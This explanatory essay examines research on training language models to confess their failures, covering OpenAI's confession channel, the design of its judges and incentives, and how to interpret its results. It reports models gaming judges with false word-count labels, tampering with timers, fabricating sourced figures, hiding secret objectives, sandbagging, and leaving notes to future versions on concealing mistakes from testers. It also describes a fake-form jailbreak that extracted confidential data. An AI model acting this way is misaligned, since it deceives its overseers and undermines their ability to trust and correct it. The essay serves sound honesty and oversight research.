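# Which failures AI models admit when trained to confess, and what that says about hidden goals

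## What a confession channel is, and what makes a failure strategic

In research on large language models, a confession is a report that a model writes on request after its answer, saying where the answer fell short of its instructions. The term comes from OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a post about an experiment on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's reasoning models. The model first wrote its response to the user, the main answer, and then wrote its confession in a separate output, the confession channel. The confession had its own reward, which depended only on honesty. Developers want such reports because a model can take a shortcut and still produce an answer that looks correct to the reader.

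OpenAI reports that the model usually admitted its failures. How much we can infer from this about a model with a hidden goal (an aim it pursues and conceals) depends on what kinds of failures OpenAI's model admitted.

### Training against a judge

A large language model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then shape its behavior with reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a numerical reward, and over many rounds it learns to write the kinds of responses that score well. A second model, called the judge, often does the scoring.

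The judge's score has to combine everything the developers care about. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety constraints, company policy and user preferences. When these conflict, training favours whatever scores best, which may be something nobody wanted.

Guessing is the simplest case. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a popular chatbot that was asked for the title of a co-author's doctoral dissertation and confidently gave three different wrong answers. Scoring that counts only correct answers encourages guessing. A model that does not know someone's birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point if it names a date, and no chance if it admits ignorance. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5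 Thinking Mini declined 52% of the time, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Most people would rather consult the newer model, but a ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead.

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the OpenAI team, describes a programming exercise in which the judge runs tests on the model's code. If the exercise is hard, the model may score higher by writing a function that passes those tests but is otherwise useless.

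Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. One evaluation that Barak and colleagues used includes a notice that the developers will not deploy a model that scores above 50%. A model that prefers to be deployed then has a reason to get questions wrong.

Scheming goes further. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), joint work with the testing group Apollo Research, defines it as pretending to be aligned with the developers' wishes while secretly pursuing some other agenda. It compares this to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers his tracks, so that he appears both law-abiding and unusually good at his job. To measure scheming, the researchers counted "covert actions", meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of information that matters to the task. They also point out that the most common deception in deployed models is much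 simpler, and consists of claiming to have finished a task when they have not.

### Three studies of trained self-report

Three studies from late 2025 tried to train models to be candid about themselves. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions, then checked whether it confessed on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) used a method called self-report fine-tuning, which trained GPT-4.1 to give some false answers to quiz questions and admit them when asked, and tested whether the model would also admit to secret objectives. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared many ways of getting the truth out of Claude models in five settings where they say false things.

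All three teams ask a model about itself and either reward candid answers or train the model to give them. Their experiments differ a good deal in whether the model had any reason to keep quiet, and the word "dishonest" covers both cases.

### Three questions to ask of a failure

The output alone rarely shows what kind of failure occurred. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and be completing a familiar pattern. It may have seen that the evidence is mixed and agreed with the user anyway, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have a goal, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief helps it achieve.

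Shi and colleagues reserve "strategic deception" for cases with evidence that the system pursues an objective, internally represents that misleading the recipient would advance it, and selects the misleading output on that basis. They call anything short of this "behavioural deception" and treat the two as ends of a continuum. The high bar is reasonable. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) notes that old poker-playing computers took money from gamblers, and there is no need to assume that those machines intended to deceive anyone.

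For confessions, a cruder sorting is mostly enough, and experimenters can at least partly carry it out. It sorts failures by whether the model knew about them, whether it hid them in the main answer, and whether it would still hide them when asked directly.

Knowledge comes first because a model cannot confess what it has not noticed. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy, and found that larger models were more accurate than smaller ones but no more honest. Wang and colleagues similarly define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. This definition excludes genuine errors but does not require intent to mislead, so a model that follows an instruction to answer incorrectly has lied in this sense.

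A model's beliefs are hard to determine, and the usual method is to remove the pressure and ask again. Wang and colleagues collected multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered correctly in neutral wording and incorrectly when the wording implied that the user meant harm. The correct answers are evidence that the model knew the answers even when it got them wrong. The evidence is often weaker for models deliberately trained to say false things. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. *Did you lie?*, a study of lie detectors, examined seven families of models trained to say false things and found only limited evidence of the underlying belief in most of them.

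There is also a question of when the model has to know that it is wrong. Wang and colleagues count a false statement as a lie even if the model was momentarily confused while writing it, as long as it generally knows better. For a confession, the relevant moment is presumably when the model looks back at its answer, since it may then notice a mistake it made unknowingly.

A model can hide a failure in its main answer without saying anything false, for example by skipping a step and not mentioning it. Shi and colleagues distinguish fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, where every sentence is true but the framing misleads. All 50 benchmarks they surveyed tested fabrication, but only nine tested omission and three touched on distortion. Omission is hard to score because someone must first specify what the model should have said. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science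 blog observe that lie detectors have a similar limitation, because they score assertions and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

The confession request calls for a list of the instructions the answer should have satisfied, with a verdict on each. To hide an omission, a model has to leave the instruction off the list or give it a false verdict, and either is easier to check than an answer that doesn't mention the omission.

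Asking a model about a failure is the only way to find out whether it is disposed to keep hiding it when asked. Li and colleagues give a clear example of a model that keeps hiding something. They had GPT-4.1 book travel for a group of visitors and confidentially instructed it to use only American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. When they asked the untrained model directly whether it had a hidden objective, it never admitted to one, in this task or any other they tried.

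### Four cases

Taken together, the answers sort failures into four kinds.

| Case | Did the model know? | Did it hide the failure in the main answer? | Would it still hide it when asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed error | No | No | No, but it has nothing to report |
| Known shortcut | Yes | Often, by leaving it out | No |
| Trick aimed at the judge | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
| Concealed goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

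An unnoticed error is a miscount, a misread instruction or a false "fact" that the model takes to be true. Many hallucinations are errors of this kind, though perhaps not all. A model that registers its own uncertainty but still states a guess as fact has taken a shortcut. If it does so because the reader's false belief would serve some purpose it has, the failure is strategic. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise counts a hallucination as deception when the false statement is strategic.

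One of OpenAI's published examples contains both a shortcut the model knew it was taking and a trick. The user asked for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. In its private reasoning, the model noted that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. A hurried person might take the same shortcut. But the model also wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, regardless of the sentence's real length. The judge in this experiment was a weaker model that was bad at counting, and Barak and colleagues describe the labels as one of the ways the model found to fool it.

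Reports from 2026 suggest that more capable systems do similar things on a larger scale. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, OpenAI disclosed that one model could not find earnings figures for a California county, so it made them up and attributed them to a legitimate source. An unreleased agent found the right answer to a question about large lakes but could not supply the required browser citation, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left instructions for its future iterations on how to conceal mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers. These notes are the most worrying of the three cases because they could limit what testers find out, but they do not show what the model would have said if a tester had asked about them.

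In the rest of this discussion, a non-strategic failure is one that the model is not trying to hide from the people who ask about it. The first three rows of the table are failures of this kind. Strategic concealment, the bottom row, is withholding or falsifying information, even when asked, because disclosure would defeat an aim of the model. Some of the literature draws the line a little differently. *AI Deception* allows the deceived party to be an evaluation system, so the chef's letter would count as deception under its definition. Shi and colleagues classify gaming the scoring as behavioural deception for now, but warn that it could gradually become strategic deception as models come to understand their situation better.

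The chef's letter shows why the direct question deserves its own column. The model deceived the judge, or at least produced labels that served to make a wrong answer look right. Yet when asked for a confession, it reported that it had not complied with the word counts and mentioned the labels. The two behaviours are consistent because the false labels were useful only while the letter was being scored. The confession is rewarded separately and cannot lower the score of the main answer, so a model that is willing to cheat can have no reason to lie about it afterwards. Barak and colleagues compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect the reward for doing so and keep the proceeds of the original offence.

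A concealed goal is different because the reason to hide it lies outside the scoring. Suppose a model wanted to steer its users towards one airline and understood who reads confessions. Admitting this would not lower its reward, but might well defeat the aim, since the developers could retrain the model or decline to release it. Separating the two rewards removes the penalty that training would otherwise attach to an admission, but does not change what people do with the admission. A strong enough habit of honest reporting might still lead the model to confess, as Li and colleagues hoped to find when they trained on quiz questions and tested on secret objectives.

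Counting confessions will not answer the question either. OpenAI's work on scheming faced a similar problem. When training makes the bad behaviour disappear, the model may have stopped scheming or may have learned to hide it better, and its behaviour looks the same either way. Likewise, when a model confesses to nothing, it may have nothing to confess or may be hiding a failure, at least where it has something to lose by telling the truth.

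## How confessions are scored, and why admitting a failure usually pays

What a model admits depends largely on what its training rewarded. OpenAI rewarded confessions separately from answers, so admitting a failure could not lower the answer's score, which removes one reason to lie. For training to favour the truth, an honest admission must also be more likely than a lie to satisfy the judge, and this varies a good deal with the kind of failure.

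### From the request to the report

A confession begins with a system message, which is an instruction from the model's operator rather than its user. The operator can send one after any answer, and the confession covers only the last answer. OpenAI wants the model to check whether that answer followed both the letter and the spirit of its instructions, including implicit ones. For example, a programmer who asks for a sorting function will rarely add that it should work on lists other than those in the tests, but a model that wrote one only for the test lists should report it.

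The first two parts of the report list the instructions and give the verdicts on them. In the third, the model lists any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls it faced.

The letter from the famous chef, which was supposed to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words, shows how this works. The model labelled its first three sentences "(12)", "(18)" and "(12)". In the English text that OpenAI published, they have 11, 19 and 20 words, though OpenAI marks the example as translated, so the original counts may differ. One would expect such mismatches if the model wrote down the required numbers without counting.

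In the confession, which OpenAI paraphrases, the model said it had fully complied with the demand to describe the sport and the chef's first impression of it, and quoted phrases from the letter as evidence. It admitted failing the word counts and mentioned its labels. It called the word counts the most stringent constraint and concluded that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

OpenAI counts this as an admission of the hack, and anyone reading the confession would know not to trust the labels. The confession is less clear about what the labels were for. It describes an attempt that fell short, but doesn't say that a false "(12)" might mislead whoever was checking.

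The model could have avoided the admission by leaving the word counts off its list, or by marking them as satisfied and citing the labels as evidence. It could also have listed as an uncertainty that some sentences might be slightly long. That evasion would have been hard to call a lie, since the model had settled for an approximation in its private reasoning.

The system message also has a security purpose. In a comment on a forum copy of the January 2026 post by Barak, Wu and colleagues, a reader described a competition to break models' safeguards. The reader had given models a fake reporting form and persuaded them that the user would see only one of its fields. More than 20 models then put confidential information in another field. A co-author of the post replied that, before deployment, developers would have to train the model to ignore spoofed requests and accept a confession request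 only from the system message. The co-author added that a confession should say that the model declined a request and why, but need not contain the restricted information itself.

### What the judge rewards

The judge scores a confession on how complete its list of objectives is, how accurate its verdicts on compliance are, and how well it covers uncertainties. Each criterion blocks one of the evasions open to the model in the chef's letter. The first is probably the hardest for the judge to apply, because it has to work out what the list should contain. That is easy when the user has spelled out the word counts. In a long programming task with many unstated expectations, the judge may overlook the same requirement that the model left out and give an incomplete confession full marks.

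The judge does not see the model's chain of thought, the private reasoning that a model such as GPT-5 Thinking writes before it answers. When a commenter asked why, one of the authors said that showing the reasoning to the judge did not seem to help much, and that the team wanted a method that would still work if future models reason in a form people cannot read.

The model writing the confession is better informed because, as Barak and colleagues point out, it is the same model that wrote the answer, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). While confessing, it can draw on everything it computed while answering, including things it never put into words. The researchers have not yet measured how much this helps, but one test they propose is to compare the model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's answers.

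The judge has less information than the model it is judging. It cannot directly check what the model believes, so it can only reward confessions that appear complete and well supported. OpenAI hopes that these are nearly always the honest ones.

OpenAI's confession training also gives the judge no ground-truth labels, meaning definitive outside answers about whether the model broke an instruction. If developers knew for certain that a model had broken a rule, they could penalise the answer directly and would have little need for a confession.

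Researchers often study misbehaviour with honeypots, which are artificial situations that tempt a model to misbehave in a way the researchers can recognise. Training on honeypots alone might teach a model to confess only when a situation looks like a safety test. Barak and colleagues argue that, because the confession judge needs no labels, developers could add confession requests to all the ordinary environments in which they train a model for release. The computation used to train honesty would then grow along with the computation used to train capability. This is still only a plan, as the original experiments used relatively little computation and data.

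A commenter on the forum suggested that if many confessions describe the same loophole in a training task, developers can also use them to fix the task. This could help even where the confessions miss a lot about the model, because each fix gives later models one fewer reason to cheat.

### Keeping the two rewards apart

A small calculation shows how much depends on scoring the confession separately from the answer.

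Suppose a hack has already fooled the judge and earned the model 1 point. The judge accepts an honest admission 90% of the time and believes a denial 50% of the time, and the model earns another point whenever the judge believes it. If the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, the model can expect 1.9 points in total from confessing and 1.5 from denying. If an admission cancels the point for the answer, confessing brings 0.9 points and denying still brings 1.5. Training therefore favors confessing in the first case and denying in the second, even though the judge is equally good in both.

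The drawback is that training still reinforces the hack. OpenAI accepts this and presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, leaving prevention to other methods.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried nearly the opposite arrangement, in which a kind of self-report does count against the answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to write programs, with instructions to make the tests pass by any means necessary. Without a penalty, 82–91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. To penalize cheating, the researchers appended a question to the finished work, asking whether the model had responded truthfully, and filled in the answer "Yes" themselves. A classifier read the model's internal state at that point and estimated how likely the model was to have cheated. The researchers multiplied this estimate by a weight and subtracted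 the result from the reward.

With a penalty weight of 10, cheating fell to about 2–4% of passing solutions, and the model also produced more honest solutions than before. The share was 39% with a weight of 1 and 53% with a weight of 0.5. Passing the tests earned 1 point and failing them honestly earned nothing, so at a weight of 0.5, a cheat that the classifier detected with complete confidence still earned half a point more than an honest failure.

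So a penalty can reduce cheating, which confessions alone are not meant to do. But a written confession is much easier to alter than the self-report in this experiment, which the model did not write. The model could escape the penalty only by cheating less or by changing how its internal state looked to the classifier.

Another penalty that Jiang and colleagues tested suggests what might follow. It came from a detector that looked at the words in the finished files. Over 240 training steps, the model came to write its shortcuts largely without comments. By then the detector gave a low score to 339 of 344 shortcuts, and cheating was back to 46% of passing solutions in training. A detector that used features of the code's structure held up over the same number of steps. But a model could keep a hack and avoid a penalty for admitting it by leaving the hack out of its confession, which is even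 simpler than rewriting its code.

### Why honesty should pay better than lying

Separate rewards do not by themselves explain why an honest confession would earn a model more than a dishonest one. The judge of confessions is also a model, and a model that has learned to fool one judge might learn to fool another. Barak and colleagues concede this, since they would not need confessions if they had a judge that no model could trick.

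They argue that training favours whichever approach is more likely to earn the reward. On a hard programming task, for example, a model might have only a 10% chance of writing a solution that passes the tests but a 50% chance of tricking the judge. The expected reward is then 0.1 for an honest attempt and 0.5 for the trick, so training favours the trick.

The model must now write a confession about what it did. It can claim that it solved the task. If the judge is as easy to trick as before, this works half the time, for an average reward of 0.5. Or it can explain how it tricked the tests, which doesn't require solving the task, so the task's difficulty no longer matters. If the judge can verify that explanation more than half the time, the model gets a higher average reward by admitting that it cheated.

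Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect that an honest account will meet this standard. It is easy to write, because a model that did something wrong on purpose can point to the evidence. It is also easy to check, because the judge only has to look where the model is pointing, whereas evaluating an answer requires looking for everything that might be wrong with it. They expect flagrant, deliberate misbehaviour to be the easiest to confess convincingly. They also report that confessions fail more often after genuine confusion than after intentional misbehaviour, which fits this account.

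Admitting a failure therefore earns a higher score on average than lying when the judge is more likely to confirm a true admission than to believe a lie. If the judge confirms a true admission 80% of the time, admitting is better than a lie that works half the time but worse than one that works 90% of the time. The 50% in the example applies to the judge of the programming task, and the corresponding figure for confessions may be higher or lower. A lie in a confession can be as small as the word "complied" next to an instruction that the judge has no particular reason to question.

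### Training against a judge that could not count

The chef's letter comes from an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately used a poor judge to test the argument. The judge, a weak model that was bad at counting, scored both the answers and the confessions.

As expected, when the model learned to exploit the weak judge that scored its answers, its accuracy appeared to improve by that judge's measure but fell by a stronger evaluator's. Over the course of training, the weak judge also became worse at detecting when the model had not complied.

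Confessions, by contrast, became more honest during training, although the same weak model scored them. The model being trained eventually confessed in nearly 100% of the cases in which it had not complied.

The result is informative because the model could easily have lied. It had already learned that a "(12)" at the end of a sentence could convince this judge, and it could have cited the same labels in its confession. Instead, it learned to admit the failure, as the argument predicts.

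The model seems to have distinguished its failures from its successes, rather than learning to confess every time. Always confessing would also score 100% on the cases of non-compliance. But Barak and colleagues report that confessions were highly accurate when the model had complied, and more accurate in those cases than the judge of the answers was.

However, the experiment used a failure that is very easy to confirm. Anyone who doubts an admission about a 20-word sentence can count the words, and even a judge that loses track over a whole letter may manage this. The experiment is good evidence that honesty can earn a model more reward than a trick it already knows, but weaker evidence that this holds when the judge has trouble understanding what the model is admitting to.

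### Where the balance tips

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied the same trade-off in a setting where they could control the rewards. They did not train confessions, and their models were small, but one of their tasks has nearly the same structure. They showed a model a Python function and asked whether it was correct. The model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program then checked. It could also answer "correct", which earned the reward without any check, even when the function had a bug. A model faces roughly the same choice in a confession, where "I complied" corresponds to "correct" and an admission that cites evidence corresponds to "buggy".

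Let b be the reward for the bluff, r the reward for a confirmed bug report, and p the fraction of the model's bug reports that the checker confirms. An honest report earns pr on average, so honesty should survive training when pr/b is greater than 1. The example from Barak and colleagues is the special case where r is 1 and b is 0.5, the average reward for a lie that works half the time.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models at ratios above and below 1 in seven conditions, which covered logic puzzles, code, and school mathematics problems with the option of answering "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the items where a bluff was possible. Runs with ratios well below 1 usually collapsed, including every run at 0.80 in one of the logic conditions. Simply comparing expected payoffs therefore predicts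 fairly well what reinforcement learning will do, at least for models of this size.

Honesty can also recover slightly below the line, which seems relevant to confessions. The checker rewards only valid reports, so the model gets better at writing them during training, and p rises. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell at first in all four runs, then recovered to 68–85%. This recovery requires the model to keep producing some honest reports while it improves. The training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above average, so once every answer is a bluff, it has no honest ones to reinforce. To show that the improvement mattered, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the rate the model had started with. All nine lottery runs that they paired with checked runs below the line collapsed.

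The other complication is that training on functions with or without bugs affects the model's answers on the other kind. Training rightly reinforces the answer "correct" for functions without bugs, but this also makes the model more likely to call buggy functions correct. In the code runs just above the line, honesty fell nearly to zero before it began to climb. When the researchers trained one model on buggy functions alone, the early fall disappeared, but after 30 steps the model was calling every correct function buggy. This implies that confession training should include many answers that complied and many that did not. Ordinary training environments presumably supply both, which further supports the plan to use them.

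Bottman and Oblomkov also checked whether the collapsed models could still tell true cases from false ones. On one version of the logic puzzles, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged afterwards. It still separated the cases in the collapsed models. The models had apparently kept the ability to distinguish them and had learned to give the answer that was rewarded.

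### When the failure is hard to explain

A commenter on the forum copy of the January post raised the most pointed objection to the incentive argument. It concerns failures that are hard both to notice and to describe, such as measurement tampering, where a model interferes with the readings people use to judge the outcome, or sandbagging on a task with no clear standard of success.

The commenter started from the three criteria. Suppose a model has subtly tampered with something, and its confession lists a few small, real faults but omits the tampering. If the judge does not notice, the list looks complete and the verdicts look accurate, so the confession gets full marks. An honest confession is also risky, because the judge may fail to follow the explanation and mark it as inaccurate or ambiguous. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the hidden tampering and a 5% chance of marking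 down the honest confession. If a successful confession earns 1 and an unsuccessful one earns nothing, silence is worth 0.999 and disclosure is worth 0.95, so the best policy is to keep quiet.

This example meets the condition that the authors' coding task illustrates, since the judge confirms an honest account far more than half the time. But a lie now works 99.9% of the time, so training could teach the model to admit its small faults but not its largest one.

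The commenter proposed a bonus that depends on the seriousness of the worst thing the model accurately confesses. A reward for completeness, by contrast, reaches its maximum as soon as the judge finds nothing missing. The commenter did not calculate how large the bonus would have to be. Let q be the chance that the judge understands an honest account, d the chance that it notices tampering the model has left out, and B the bonus, given only when the judge understands the account. With a base reward of 1, the expected reward is q × (1 + B) for disclosure and 1 − d for silence. If q is 95% and d is 0.1%, disclosure has the higher expected reward when B is greater than about 0.05, or 5% of the base reward.

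That bonus is modest. But the commenter also considered accounts that the judge has only a 20% chance of understanding, which require a bonus about 4 times the base reward. The commenter thought this sort of bonus would probably work for most flagrant hacks, though perhaps not for sandbagging on tasks that are hard to score.

One of the authors replied that the team was exploring ways to give the judge more power, such as letting it use more computation than the model it is judging. They were also shaping the reward so that leaving any tampering or judgement call out of a confession carries a heavy penalty. The same arithmetic can estimate how large that penalty must be. If P is the penalty when the judge catches an omission, silence is worth 1 − d − d × P, which must be less than q. The table gives the break-even values of P for a few cases. The probabilities of 0.1%, 95% and 20% are the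 commenter's, and the others are for comparison.

| Judge notices an omission | Judge understands an honest account | Value of silence | Value of disclosure | Bonus needed | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 49 |
| 1% | 95% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.999 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 799 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 3.75 | 15 |

The penalty has to be large when the judge rarely catches anything. At a detection rate of 0.1%, it must be 49 times the base reward, even for an account that is easy to understand. At 1%, it falls to 4 times the base reward, and above 5% no penalty would be necessary. The two parts of the authors' reply therefore depend on each other, and the stronger judge matters more. A stronger judge would probably also understand honest accounts more often, which helps with either remedy.

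Large bonuses create a different problem because they can reward false confessions. If an accurate report of full compliance earns 1 and a serious admission earns 5, a model with nothing to confess earns more on average by inventing a serious failure whenever the judge would accept it more than 20% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments suggest that trouble could start even with a judge that never accepts an invented failure. In their code task, a bug report on a correct function could not earn anything, because no input would make the function fail. Yet when they raised the ratio pr/b to 3, their two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct after 100 training steps, down from 80% and 74% before training. This loss did not occur at a ratio of 2.

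A bonus of 4 would go well past that point for any failure that is easy to explain. With a 95% chance of being understood, the ratio comes to about 4.75. The bonus would have to be large for obscure failures and small for obvious ones, but the commenter proposed measuring seriousness, which does not track obscurity very closely. These numbers are rough. The ceiling in the code task comes from how strongly training on buggy functions affected the models' verdicts on correct ones, and high ratios did almost no harm on the logic puzzles. A confession also contains many verdicts rather than one. Still, relying on the bonus alone seems risky.

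A large bonus may be needed only early in training. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on logic puzzles at a ratio of 3 for 100 steps, then cut the ratio to 0.95, and the model remained 89–99% honest for another 100 steps. When the same model was trained at 0.95 from the start, its honesty fell to 6–48% before recovering. If confessions behave similarly, a large early bonus might teach a model to report serious failures, and a smaller one could then maintain the habit. Nobody appears to have tried this with confessions, and it would help only if the judge could recognise a good account of subtle tampering.

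The author's reply also argued that developers can train models to confess hard judgement calls without resolving them first. When a request falls on the boundary of a safety policy, it may be very difficult to work out whether the model should refuse, but the model should clearly mention the difficulty in its confession. Developers can therefore train it to do so every time. This argument is persuasive for ambiguities that the judge can also recognise once the model raises them. It helps less with the commenter's example, in which the judge may not follow the account at all.

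Earlier in the same thread, a commenter had raised a more general form of the problem, worrying that a model might report whatever a human would have said after looking at the signals that are easy to measure. The model would then report "this is fine" whenever the outcome looked fine to a human. The judge would have to check the answer itself to verify that report, so confessions would lose their advantage, which depends on the model pointing to a specific fault. The commenter still thought confession training would probably be powerful against flagrant hacks in the near term.

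One author answered that a model would learn to make such statements if it could predict perfectly what it could get away with. If its predictions were less than perfect, confessing would be safer, because a judge is very unlikely to disbelieve an admission that comes with evidence. The reply depends on that claim about the judge. In the example of subtle tampering, the model's prediction is slightly less than perfect, and silence still scores higher. This happens when the judge misunderstands honest accounts more often than it catches omissions. That is almost certainly not the case for a hard-coded test or a miscounted sentence, but it could easily be the case for tampering that would puzzle a human expert.

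Another participant suggested planting subtle opportunities for cheating in the training tasks. The developers would know in advance what the cheat looked like, so the judge could recognise an honest report of it and catch an omission. Both probabilities in the table would rise. But the developers would have to give the judge the answers for these tasks, and the model would have to generalise to cheats that nobody had planted. Someone replying in the thread doubted that this would work on a model that schemes competently, because it might recognise which cases were planted. They were more hopeful about models of roughly human ability, because these already generalise their instruction-following training to many new situations.

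## Which failures the models admitted

OpenAI tested its confession-trained model on tasks that were unlike its training tasks and tended to provoke reward hacking, instruction violations, hallucinations and scheming. The researchers asked for a confession after each answer. When the model misbehaved, it was very likely to say so. OpenAI reports that, averaged across these tests, the probability that the model failed to comply and did not confess was 4.4%.

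The unfamiliar tasks matter because a model could learn which confessions a judge rewards on one kind of task without learning to be candid in general. The researchers also changed the judge. In training, the judge had a generic instruction to score each confession for accuracy. To measure how often the model confessed on the stress tests, the researchers told a judge which misbehaviour the test was meant to provoke and asked whether the confession suggested that the model had done it. One of them explained in a public comment that on the sandbagging test, for example, the judge looked for an admission that the model had answered problems incorrectly, because the team did not want to give credit to a model that sandbagged and confessed only to an improper tone.

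That standard is stricter than checking whether the confession contains any true admission, but it is also narrow, because a model that did two things wrong and admitted only the one under test would presumably still count as having confessed.

### What the 4.4% measures

A model's answer either follows the instructions or does not, and the model then reports either compliance or a failure, so there are four possible outcomes.

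| | The model reports compliance | The model reports a failure |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer complied** | True negative | False positive |
| **The answer did not comply** | False negative (a miss) | True positive |

The 4.4% is the share of misses among all answers, including those where nothing went wrong. It is easy to misread as the share of failures that the model kept quiet about. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* encourages this misreading by describing it as the rate at which the model broke a rule "and then hid it". That wording also implies an intention that the number does not measure, and OpenAI attributes almost all of the misses to genuine confusion. An MIT Technology Review article, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, describes the model as owning up "most of the time", which is vaguer but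 safer.

To get the share of failures that the model didn't confess, we divide 4.4% by the share of answers that failed. If the model fails on 20 of every 100 answers, it doesn't confess 4.4 of those 20 failures, or 22%. If it fails on 50, the figure is about 9%. The failure rates in the table are illustrative.

| Answers that fail | Failures the model does not confess | Failures it confesses |
|---|---|---|
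| 10% | 44% | 56% |
| 20% | 22% | 78% |
| 50% | 9% | 91% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% |

So the same 4.4% could come from a model that admits nearly all its failures or one that admits little more than half. Since OpenAI built the tests to provoke failures, the failure rates were probably not very low, and the lower rows of the table are more likely to be near the truth than the top one. But the rates surely differed from test to test, which the average also hides. For example, a model might get 90% of answers wrong on one test and fail to admit 5% of those failures, then get 10% wrong on another and fail to admit 43%. Unadmitted failures would make up 4.5% of answers on the first test and 4.3% on the second, for an average of 4.4%, although the confessions are far less reliable on the second.

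Nitika Sharma, writing on the data-science site Analytics Vidhya, read values for each type of test off OpenAI's chart. By this reading, misses made up 7.6% of answers on the hallucination tests, 2.9% on the scheming tests and 2.5% on the instruction-following tests. For the hacking tests, Sharma instead gives the share of answers where the model failed and confessed, which was 89.7%. These numbers are secondhand and deserve some caution, though they are consistent with the published average. If the four types count equally, that average implies that misses made up 4.6% of answers on the hacking tests.

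On that assumption, the model failed on about 94% of its answers to the hacking tests and confessed to about 95% of those failures. That confession rate is probably the clearest success in the results. The hallucination and instruction figures are harder to interpret, because a low share of misses can mean that the model confessed reliably or that it rarely failed.

Even in the hacking tests, confessions that reported full compliance were wrong at least 45% of the time. About 10% of answers drew such a confession, including the 4.6% in which the model failed and didn't admit it. Good behaviour was so rare on these tests that even a small number of missed failures made up a large part of the clean reports.

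In ordinary use, the problem would more likely be false alarms. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers fail, and that it confesses to 91% of those failures but also reports a failure in 3% of its good answers. Out of 10,000 answers, it would admit 182 of the 200 failures and report failures in 294 good answers, so over 60% of its confessions would be mistaken. A developer could accept this if confessions are easy to check, and OpenAI describes the errors it saw as typically benign. Sharma says that false positives usually happen when the model gets confused or reads an instruction too strictly. The overly strict readings may even help a developer find badly worded instructions.

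### From tampered timers to invented facts

The tests covered very different kinds of failure, and a confession adequate for one would leave out the important part of another.

Reward hacking fits the method best. The Decoder describes an OpenAI diagram in which an AI agent passes programming tests by manipulating a timer, then admits this in its confession. Presumably the tests measured how fast the code ran, so the tampering made slow code look fast. Reporting only that the code passed every test would be true but uninformative. An adequate confession has to state that the user wanted fast code, that the code is not fast, and that it passed only because the model altered the timer. Anyone can then check the line of code that changes the timer. The confession about the chef's letter fell a little short of this standard because it didn't explain what the false labels were for.

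To report that it skipped or broke an instruction, the model first has to find the instruction. This is easy for explicit instructions, because the model can see both the request and its answer when it confesses. If the user asked for five examples and the model gave four, it can count them. This may be why Sharma's figure for misses is lowest here, although the model may also have broken fewer instructions than on the other tests.

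Confessing gets harder when instructions conflict, as they did in some of the stress tests. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which a system message from the operator normally takes priority over a user's request. If a shop tells its assistant never to promise a refund, and a customer talks it into promising one, the assistant could truthfully report that it did what the customer asked. To confess adequately, it has to state the shop's rule, recognise that the rule took priority, and report that it broke the rule.

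Unauthorised shortcuts often leave no trace in the answer. Suppose a user asks for a summary of 40 documents, and the model reads 10 of them and writes a good summary. The summary may not visibly break any instruction, which is why OpenAI asks the model to report on implicit instructions and on whether it "cut corners". An adequate confession would say that the model left 30 documents unread and that the summary seems to cover all 40. It would be much less useful to say, under uncertainties and judgement calls, that the model concentrated on the most relevant material.

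The scheming tests come closest to this kind of failure, since they were designed to tempt the model into deceptive shortcuts. OpenAI found that models admitted bad behaviour in their confessions even when they hid it in the main answer. But the tests covered only what a model did during a single task, so they don't show whether it would admit to a longer-term aim if it had one.

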